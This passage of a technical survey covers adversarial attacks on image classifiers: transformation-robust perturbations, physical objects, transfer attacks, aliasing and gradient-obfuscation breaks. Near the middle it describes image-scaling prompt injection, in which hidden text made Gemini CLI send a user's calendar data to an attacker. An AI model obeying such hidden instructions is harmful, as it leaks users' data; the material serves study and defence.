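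The attack estimates the average over all possible rotations and shifts, because it can't be computed exactly. At each step the attack draws new transformations from T, applies them to the current x′, computes a gradient for each transformed copy and moves x′ along the average gradient. To do this, it must carry each gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. This is easy for flat pictures, because every transformation has the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A moves and blends pixels and b adds brightness or noise. If g is the gradient at the transformed picture, the chain rule gives Aᵀg for the original. For a rotation, this roughly means rotating the picture, computing the gradient there and rotating the gradient back.

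Rendering a solid object has the same form once the pose and lighting are fixed, since each screen pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The group modified a renderer to report which points of the texture each screen pixel shows, and recomputed the matrix of weights for every new pose. They averaged over batches of 40 views and, because recomputing the matrix was slow, reused up to 32 of those views in the next step.

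### A turtle that looks like a rifle

All their tests used Inception v3 with randomly chosen target classes. For flat pictures, they took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and tested each adversarial version under 1,000 random transformations. These combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifts, small brightness changes and noise. For solid objects, they took ten computer models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and made 20 textures for each, one per target class. They viewed each of the resulting 200 simulated objects in 100 random poses.

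They also printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. For these objects, they widened T to cover camera noise, lighting from half to double strength, and the printer's considerable colour errors. The table shows how the classifier labelled the results, in per cent. In the first two rows, the middle column is 100 minus the other two.

| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | True class |
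|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 96.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 200 simulated objects | 83.4 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Printed turtle (target: rifle) | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Printed baseball (target: espresso) | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier almost never chose the true class. When it didn't label the turtle a rifle, it usually chose something like a revolver or a holster, and it often labelled the baseball as coffee or a bakery. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It classified only 70.0% of the unaltered flat pictures correctly under the same transformations, so the transformations themselves account for a small part of the loss of accuracy on flat pictures.

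Results varied widely across the simulated objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and a few objects were classified as their target in far fewer poses than the rest. The physical evidence comes from two objects and one network whose weights the attackers had. Some of the perturbations are plainly visible, but the group counts them as adversarial because a person can still recognise the object.

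### The price of a wider range

According to Athalye and colleagues, a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. Surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes less change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Their solid objects had to work from every side, and the reported perturbation, measured as colour distance per pixel, is about a hundred times as large for these as for the flat pictures.

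The earlier toy classifier, with its random weights of +1 or −1, shows where this price comes from. There, a perturbation with ε = 0.01 lowered the clean score of 10 by 100 until a shift misaligned it. Suppose the attacker now prepares for 25 different shifts. Across those shifts each entry of the perturbation meets 25 different weights and can't oppose them all, so the best it can do is go against the majority:

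δᵢ = −ε · sign(sum of the 25 weights that entry i meets)

Among 25 random signs, the majority outnumbers the minority by about √(2 × 25/π) ≈ 4 on average. An entry therefore lowers the score under about 14.5 of the shifts and raises it under the other 10.5, which leaves 4/25, or 16%, of its full effect. Under each of the 25 shifts, the perturbation lowers the score by about 16, give or take 1, from 10 to about −6. With the same ε as before, the attack now works at all 25 positions.

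If the attack must work under K shifts, its effect under each is about 100 · √(2/(πK)), or 80/√K. This drops to 10 at about 64 shifts, where the attack stops working. Covering more shifts requires increasing ε with the square root of their number. A single known position needs an ε of just over 0.001, 25 positions need about 0.006, and 400 need at least 0.025. The unaware attacker from the earlier calculation would have needed 0.1 for even a 16% chance after one unplanned shift, so an attacker who plans for the shifts can use a much smaller ε.

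The penalty should be smaller in a real network. Neighbouring weights there are related, so the 25 weights applied to each entry agree more often than coin flips would.

Some ranges of transformation still defeat every perturbation. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing every pixel with a random value, which destroys the image as well as the perturbation. They also offer no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. The turtle remained adversarial in lighting they hadn't modelled precisely, but that was an experimental finding.

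### The stop-sign dispute

At about the same time, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked road sign classifiers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised one perturbation over a set of photographs of signs taken under different conditions, whereas EOT draws simulated transformations. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their two kinds of attack, a full-size printed poster that covers the sign and stickers that change only certain parts of it, which a mask in the optimisation selects. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the attackers' target label in 100% of the images taken in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

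Lu and colleagues' own printed signs had mostly failed to fool the YOLO detector as the camera moved back. They replied that autumn with a paper whose title states its finding, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The exchange seems to have been friendly, since the group behind the stickers shared its data and commented on the manuscript.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of network. A sign classifier labels a picture that is mostly sign, while a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene as well as name it. The 2019 review supports Lu's group on the practical question, noting that autonomous vehicles more commonly use detectors than classifiers. The 84.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about what a self-driving car would do.

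The stickers in Lu's finding had been optimised against a classifier, so trying them on a detector tests whether an attack built for one network works on another. It provides little evidence about signs optimised against the detector itself. The title's claim is limited to "currently", so it doesn't rule out such an attack succeeding later.

Athalye and colleagues argue that the sticker method needs many photographs of each object, which may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that it doesn't extend readily to solid shapes. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that attacks using physical objects require the attacker to alter every object of interest, and that people can see the alterations. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the objects unchanged.

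### Why preparation also helps against unseen models

An attack transfers when a perturbation built on one network also fools another. Plain iterative attacks transfer poorly. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built examples on Inception v3 at ε = 15. The basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 99.9% of the time but the closely related Inception v4 only 14.8% of the time. The cruder one-step method fooled Inception v4 23.5% of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute the iterative method's poor transfer to overfitting, because many small steps fit the perturbation to details of one network that others don't share.

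Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, spell out the analogy with training. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the network under attack to the training data, and the unseen networks to the test data. Cropping, flipping and resizing training images reduces overfitting, so an attacker might do the same while building the perturbation.

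If f is a network and T is a transformation that hardly changes its loss on clean pictures, then f(T(x)) is another network that performs about as well and has a different gradient. An attacker who transforms the input can therefore also be seen as attacking a group of related networks without training any of them. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) describes the transformed copies as an implicit ensemble.

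*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* connects survival and transfer directly. At each step, its attack averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture. This produced noise-resistant examples that also survived rotation, blur and JPEG better. The averaging also raised the success rate of transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 from 50.1% to 80.6%. The attack used 100 gradient computations per picture with or without averaging, so the gain wasn't due to extra computing.

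The paper's explanation is that a trained network's gradient fluctuates between very similar pictures, and that these fluctuations are peculiar to the network. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a picture removes them and keeps the part that other networks share. The toy case can't reproduce this, because a linear classifier has the same gradient at every picture and averaging would change nothing. The effect therefore depends on real networks being nonlinear. The examples were made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-34, so the survival result measures survival on an unseen network, not on the one under attack.

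### Resizing, shifting and darkening

Before computing the gradient at each step, Xie and colleagues' attack has a 50% chance of resizing the picture to a random side length between 299 and 329 pixels and padding it to 330. It uses one random draw per step, whereas EOT averages over many. Resizing and padding raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum, a running average of the gradients from successive steps, raised it to 63.9%, compared with 36.6% for momentum alone. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. Against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet (one trained on adversarial examples), the combined attack succeeded only 7.0% of the time.

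Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, used shifts. Preparing for every shift of up to k pixels in both directions means (2k + 1)² gradients per step, or 225 for k = 7. They avoid this by assuming that the gradient at a shifted picture is nearly the same as at the original. In that case one gradient is enough. The attacker shifts it 225 ways and takes a weighted average, which is the same as blurring it with a 15 × 15 kernel W:

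x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(x, y))

With equal weights, this is the majority vote from the toy case in two dimensions. Weights that decline with distance worked better in their tests. The perturbation is visibly smoother, which fits the earlier point that coarse patterns still match after a small movement.

The group supports the assumption by showing that the average loss barely changes for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but that isn't quite the right evidence. If shifts left a network's output unchanged on every input, including adversarial ones, the gradient would move with the picture. Shifting the gradients back and averaging them would then return the original gradient, and no shift would have weakened an attack in the first place. The shortcut suits a network whose gradient stays in place while the picture moves, as the toy classifier's does.

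Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples using four ordinary networks together and tested them on eight defended models. Examples made with random resizing alone fooled the defended models 62% of the time on average, and blurring the gradient as well raised this to 82%.

The "scale" in Lin and colleagues' scale-invariant attack refers to pixel values. The attack averages gradients over five copies of the picture, at full, half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of its original brightness. Lin and colleagues found the loss nearly constant for factors from 0.1 to 1.3, so the darkest copy lies slightly outside the range they had checked. The copies help because each gives a different gradient. They can't help by making the perturbation survive brightness changes, since those hardly weaken ordinary attacks. For examples built on Inception v3, average success on six unseen networks rose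 from about 30% to 49%. With resizing and blurring added, and four source networks instead of one, the attack fooled three adversarially trained networks 93.5% of the time.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Each of these papers chose its own baselines, but Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They built most examples on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16 (in brightness levels). The table gives average success rates in per cent, calculated from their results, for seven ordinary networks that weren't used to make the examples and for five defended models. Every attack in the table is built on the momentum method.

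| Transformation used in the attack | Ordinary networks | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Shifts (blurred gradient) | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Darker copies | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| Many operations with random perturbations (OPS) | 96.5 | 82.0 |

Blurring the gradient helps attacks on defended models and slightly hurts attacks on ordinary ones, so its overall average is almost the same as with no transformation. This suits its purpose, since Dong and colleagues designed it for defended models, but it isn't a general improvement.

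Even weak attacks have high success rates against defended models. An attack counts as successful if it produces any wrong label, and the weakest iterative attack succeeded about 40% of the time against the adversarially trained network, probably because that network also mislabels many clean pictures.

The strongest recent methods transform parts of the picture separately or combine many operations. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) suggests that transforming blocks separately helps because it shifts the network's attention, whereas transforming the whole picture in one way may leave that attention on the same regions.

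But newer methods aren't always better. Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks do worse than an early extension of random resizing that averages over several sizes, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. One method that masks parts of the picture had an average success rate of 39.7% over all the models, including the ResNet-50 itself, against 38.3% for momentum with no transformation. Their own comparison gives every attack ten steps but doesn't fix the number of gradients computed per step, so attacks that average over many copies use more computation. The ordinary networks they tested all date from 2021 or earlier.

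Results also depend heavily on the target. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), transformation-based attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet less than 35% of the time on average, and did better when combined with the paper's own gradient calculation. Lin and colleagues' 93.5% includes results on a network of the same kind, but their examples were built on four source networks at once. With a single ResNet as the source, their full combination fooled the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet 56.4% of the time.

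## Can a transformation cause the error by itself?

Just rotating and shifting a photograph is often enough to make a network mislabel it. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* measures how often this happens when an attacker picks the rotation and shift. The attacker could rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the areas this left empty. A person could still easily name the object.

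The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and the experimenters compared three ways of choosing them:

- Gradient search starts from a random choice and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, adjusting the angle and shifts to raise the loss.
- Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all, and succeeds if any of them causes an error.
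- Worst-of-ten search draws ten combinations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in per cent.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 2.8 | 31.4 |

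Using two hundred gradient steps to search for a harmful rotation and shift did about as much damage as picking one at random. With pixel perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached much the same loss from any starting point. When the experimenters plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, and a search that only climbs stops at whichever peak is nearest. They suspect that having only three parameters, the angle and two shifts, makes this worse, because a search over hundreds of thousands of pixel values can usually still find a direction that increases the loss.

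A tester who relied on gradients would therefore measure 63% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network, although its worst-case accuracy is below 3%. The more effective searches are also easier to run because they need only the network's outputs.

Rotation did more harm than shifting. On CIFAR-10, a grid search over angles alone cut accuracy to 24.7%, and one over shifts alone cut it to 66.2%. The errors aren't caused by parts of the picture moving out of the frame. In a separate test, the researchers padded the ImageNet pictures with black so that nothing was cut off, and trained a network on the padded pictures. Grid search lowered its accuracy to 15.4%, further than without the padding.

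### Training and voting

The obvious fix is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random (data augmentation). A version that needs more computation draws ten random transformations of each training picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. The group also tried voting, where the network classifies several randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. In the table, accuracy is in per cent and "attacked" means under grid search.

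| Dataset | Training | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

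Random augmentation helped greatly on CIFAR-10 but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-ten training did better on both, but took about six times as long as ordinary training. Voting helps because random transformations cause fewer errors than those an attacker chooses. However, it lowers clean accuracy if the network handles random transformations badly, as with the standard CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.6% to 80.4%. Even with the best ImageNet combination, the attacker could make the network misclassify about a quarter of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly.

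Training against pixel perturbations gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples had 6.0% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts, and an MNIST network trained the same way did much worse than an ordinary one (1.2% against 26.0%). Attacks that combined a rotation and shift with a pixel perturbation reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. Resistance to one kind of change is therefore little evidence of resistance to the other.

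### Ordinary photographs, moved by one pixel

These attacks search for a harmful transformation. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, without searching for a harmful shift, and checked whether the network's top label changed.

How often the label changed depended on how the photograph was framed. When a random square was cut out of it, resized to fit the network and then moved by one pixel, the label changed 5–14% of the time across several versions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. When the photograph was shrunk, placed on a black background and moved by one pixel, the label changed 11–29% of the time. People can't see the one-pixel shift in either case.

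This is surprising because these networks are built from convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. Shifting the picture should only shift the filter's output, and averaging that output over all positions should give the same result as before.

The weak point is subsampling. To save computation, a network repeatedly discards positions, typically keeping every second one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each pair. It turns the signal

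0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

into 0, 1, 0, 1. Move the signal by one position and the pairs fall differently, so the layer returns 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

Samples represent a signal faithfully only if there are at least two per cycle of its highest frequency. Below that rate, fine detail appears as a false coarse pattern, which depends on where the samples fall. This effect is called aliasing. Subsampling accumulates through a network. Azulay and Weiss tested InceptionResNetV2, which ultimately keeps about one position in 60 in each direction, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. When they trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time for early layers, and more often for deeper ones.

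### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing, called anti-aliasing, is to blur a signal before discarding samples. Zhang's version of max-pooling takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result with weights 1, 2, 1, and then drops every second value. The signal above now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, and its shifted copy gives 0.75 throughout, so both average 0.75.

With a slightly wider blur, a ResNet50 gave the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an ImageNet photograph 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards information. The gain in consistency was modest, since about four in five disagreements remained.

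Azulay and Weiss explain why blurring can't guarantee more. For example, a signal with a single 1 in it and a copy moved by one position become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and subsampling. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer passes on only values above 5, it returns nothing for the original and a 6 for the copy. Networks need such nonlinear steps, and each one can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, anti-aliased networks still changed their label about 15% of the time when a small picture moved by one pixel on a black background. A CIFAR-10 network without subsampling was fully invariant, but this approach takes too much computation to be practical for larger pictures.

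### Models trained on far more data

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the test with OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels. They report that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of images. That figure needs some care, because they counted a change whenever the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class became a different one, and they let an attacker choose the direction of the shift.

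Labels were steadier. The worst one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's label for 14.6% of images and DINOv2's for 6.6%, while a random one changed them for 5.6% and 2.4%. An ordinary ResNet50 changed its label for 13.6% of images under the worst shift and 5.5% under a random one. DINOv2 is therefore about twice as stable as ResNet50, while OpenCLIP shows no gain from its training data. The OpenCLIP comparison is rough because its labels came from a different kind of classifier.

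Some anti-aliased networks are provably unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side returns on the other. In a realistic shift, such as when a camera turns, a new column of the scene comes into view instead. One of these networks still changed its label for 2.7% of images under the worst realistic one-pixel shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) extends the approach to transformers, the design used in most recent vision models. It reports about 99% consistency under cyclic shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and better results than similar models under realistic shifts, though the method needs more computation.

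Shifman and Weiss's method changes the input without changing the network. It scores every possible crop of a picture by a fixed rule and classifies the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still in the frame and still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. The rule doesn't have to find the object, and even a random filter works. With a random filter, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 1.3% of images, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method guarantees nothing for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and its guarantee weakens as shifts grow.

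Such tests are harder to run on vision-language models because a transformation may change the right answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) points out that rotating a picture can change whether the ball on the left is blue, but shouldn't change whether there is an elephant in the room. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that models of several sizes fail on rotated variants of the same image, and do worst on symbolic sketches. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image encoder seems to retain the invariance, which is then lost in the language part, so aliasing in the encoder can't fully explain that model's failures.

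### Pictures that change when a system shrinks them

Many systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and shrinking is also a form of subsampling. If a system shrinks a picture tenfold in each direction by keeping one pixel in every hundred, an attacker can control everything the model receives by altering only those pixels. Methods that blend neighbouring pixels are vulnerable too, because they give some pixels more weight than others.

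According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), for an image-scaling attack to succeed, the full-size picture must look like a harmless original and the shrunken one must look like whatever the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) emphasises.

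Here, shrinking the picture creates the attack instead of weakening it. The model may be reading its input correctly, since a person shown the shrunken picture would see the same thing. The attack works because the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees.

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on deployed products. The pictures contained instructions that became readable only after shrinking, a form of prompt injection (planting text that a model treats as a command). In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which had access to other applications through a service called Zapier and was configured to approve every action automatically. The assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The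 attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, so they had no way to notice the instructions.

Those demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it works. *Chameleon* (2025) claims success rates of 87–91%. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 58.75% on four closed vision-language models, using 300 test cases. When they tried their pictures on web agents, the agents perceived the hidden instructions more often, but the attack compromised their behaviour only about 4% of the time.

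Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking pictures at all. It advises against searching for the least vulnerable scaling method. If a system must shrink pictures, it should show the user a preview of what the model will receive. The firm thinks it is more important to prevent text in a picture from ever triggering a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation, which would also help against other kinds of prompt injection.

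Others have tried to prevent or detect the attack in the picture itself. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that earlier preventive measures were incompatible with existing scaling methods or degraded the picture, and proposes detection instead. One simple check shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back blurred but recognisable, whereas an attack picture becomes a different image.

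### Which clean pictures are unstable?

Clean inputs are more stable than adversarial ones only on average. Some adversarial rotations are hard to undo by turning the picture a little more, because a significant fraction of the images in the grid searches had errors at 20% or more of the tested combinations. A shrunken picture of a written instruction would presumably also stay readable after a slight rotation.

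Clean pictures vary just as much in how easily a transformation changes their label. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test photograph was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even with the kind of cropping used in training.

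They attribute this to the way photographers frame their subjects. Nearly all the training pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face in a centred close-up. A network can learn to ignore small shifts in such pictures but not in a picture of a distant terrier among other objects. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, too, augmentation mainly stabilised predictions for pictures prepared in the same way as the augmented ones.

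A detector that treats instability as a sign of attack would therefore raise most of its false alarms on unusual photographs, and testing it on typical ones would give too low a false-alarm rate. Checking the result with a second network may not help much, because the three networks that Azulay and Weiss compared were all trained on the same biased dataset and became unstable on atypical photographs at similar rates.

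## Why did defences that transform the input look strong, and how were they broken?

If a small rotation or crop undoes many adversarial perturbations, a defender can transform every picture before classifying it. Two groups tested this idea on ImageNet in late 2017 and presented their results at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Both defences recovered much of the accuracy that attacks had removed, but accuracy fell to 0% for both when attackers took the transformation into account.

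### Five transformations and a retrained network

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations with a ResNet-50:

- Cropping takes 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Each square covers about 16% of the picture.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves only eight brightness levels per colour.
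- JPEG compression saves the picture at quality 75.
- Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and builds the smoothest picture that roughly agrees with the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of other photographs. For each position it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million, picks one at random and trims the overlaps to hide the seams.

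For total variance minimisation, let x be the incoming picture and m a mask that is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest. The method looks for the picture z that minimises

‖m · (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels. The first term keeps z close to the surviving pixels, and the second penalises fine variation, which includes much of a typical perturbation.

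Quilting builds its result entirely from patches of clean photographs, which makes it seem even safer. But the attacker still influences which patches are used, because the method picks them by their similarity to the altered picture.

Guo and colleagues first transformed the attacked pictures before giving them to an ordinary network. The network classified 40–60% of them correctly after cropping, and 30–40% after total variance minimisation or quilting. The most they could expect was 76%. They suspected that the network did poorly because it had never seen quilted or smoothed pictures, so they retrained it on pictures transformed in the same way.

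The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent. In the second column, the attacker built the perturbations on the original network. In the other columns, the attacker had the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation in front of it. The perturbations' ℓ2 norm averaged 6% of the picture's.

| Attack | Quilting, attack built on original network | Quilting | Total variance minimisation | Cropping |
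|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| One step | 65.5 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 49.5 |
| Basic iterative | 65.6 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| DeepFool | 65.2 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.1 | 30.5 | 48.4 | 41.1 |

Quilting lost up to half of its accuracy when the attacker had the defended network's weights, even if the attacker didn't know the images were being quilted. Much of the strong results in the second column therefore came from the attacker crafting adversarial examples on a different network.

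Guo and colleagues still considered the remaining accuracy good, since an adversarially trained network they used for comparison kept only 1.8% against DeepFool. They thought their best defences, total variance minimisation and quilting, worked because an attacker can't easily compute gradients through them and because both are random, so a perturbation has to work for a range of possible pictures instead of one.

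### Random resizing and padding

The defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on randomness alone. It resizes a 299 × 299 picture to a random side length r between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 × 331. A picture of side r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 possible patterns across all 32 sizes. The network needs no retraining. With the defence, Inception v3 still correctly classified 97.3% of the clean pictures it had classified correctly without it. Xie's group later used nearly the same operation to make attacks transfer better.

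They tested three attackers. The first knew about the network but not the defence. The second knew about the defence and attacked one fixed pattern, with the picture in the centre. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions for each size. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, one pattern attacked | Defence, 21 patterns attacked |
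|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Later work quotes 32.8% as the defence's accuracy under its authors' strongest attack. But the same one-step attack left the undefended network with 33.0% accuracy, so the defence had no measurable benefit against it. The iterative attacks, by contrast, defeated the undefended network completely but failed against the random patterns.

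Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as they later did for transfer between networks. The images' closeness to the decision boundary probably contributes too, since DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack normally stop just across it. In a separate test, random brightness changes alone brought accuracy on the DeepFool images back to 79.4%. The same changes raised accuracy on one-step images at ε = 2 only from 33.2% to 34.9%, while resizing and padding raised it to 65.1%.

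The group acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but they ruled this out as "computationally impossible" and added that such an attack might not converge.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second in a competition at NIPS 2017, another machine-learning conference. It scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while the same network without the defence scored 0.773 and came 56th out of 107. The score was an average over attacks, so if one of the 156 had defeated the defence on every picture, the score would have dropped by less than 0.01.

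### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues argue in *Obfuscated Gradients* that defences like these leave adversarial examples in place and only stop attackers from finding them by following the gradient. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients don't exist or point the wrong way. The simplest case is rounding each pixel to one of eight brightness levels. As a pixel gets brighter, the output stays constant and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. JPEG has the same problem because it rounds the amount of each wave pattern in the image.

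Stochastic gradients depend on random choices that the defence makes each time it classifies a picture. The attacker can compute the correct gradient for one set of choices, but the next set will have a different gradient.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per step, so over a hundred steps, factors of 0.9 shrink a gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and factors of 1.1 make it about 14,000 times larger. This affects defences that clean a picture through many passes of a neural network, such as PixelDefend, which uses a generative model.

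| Transformation | Kind of obfuscation | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer brightness levels, JPEG | Shattered | BPDA |
| Cropping and rescaling | Stochastic | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT |
| Total variance minimisation, quilting | Shattered and stochastic | BPDA and EOT together |

If a defence g cleans a picture through a long loop, gradients computed through that loop can vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the attacker avoid the loop by finding a function h whose outputs g doesn't change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z and computes gradients through f(h(z)), where f is the classifier.

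### Replacing the missing gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. The defended classifier computes f(g(x)), where g is the transformation. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, which describes how each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The second factor is an ordinary gradient of the classifier, so the difficulty comes only from J(x).

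A defence of this type has to return a picture that looks like the one it received, or the classifier would fail on clean pictures too. So g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x itself has the identity matrix as its derivative, and BPDA puts this matrix in place of J:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

In practice, the attacker transforms the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed picture and applies that gradient to the original.

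Even if g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g need not be 1. Rounding, for example, stays close to x, but its graph is a staircase with a derivative of zero on each flat step. Treating the derivative as 1 still works because the attacker cares about changes large enough to cross a step.

With eight levels between 0 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.143 apart. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.031 can move a pixel to the next level in a chosen direction only if it starts within 0.031 of the rounding threshold on that side. If brightness values are spread evenly, that is true of about 22% of pixels. Those pixels change by 0.143 after rounding and the rest don't change, so the average change is 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031. This matches the change the attacker made before rounding, as the identity predicts, even though the exact derivative is zero for nearly every pixel.

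BPDA uses the approximation only in the backward pass. The attacker still runs the real transformation in the forward pass at every step, which shows whether the perturbation survives it. Athalye and colleagues report that using the approximation in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because the approximate gradient makes each step slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

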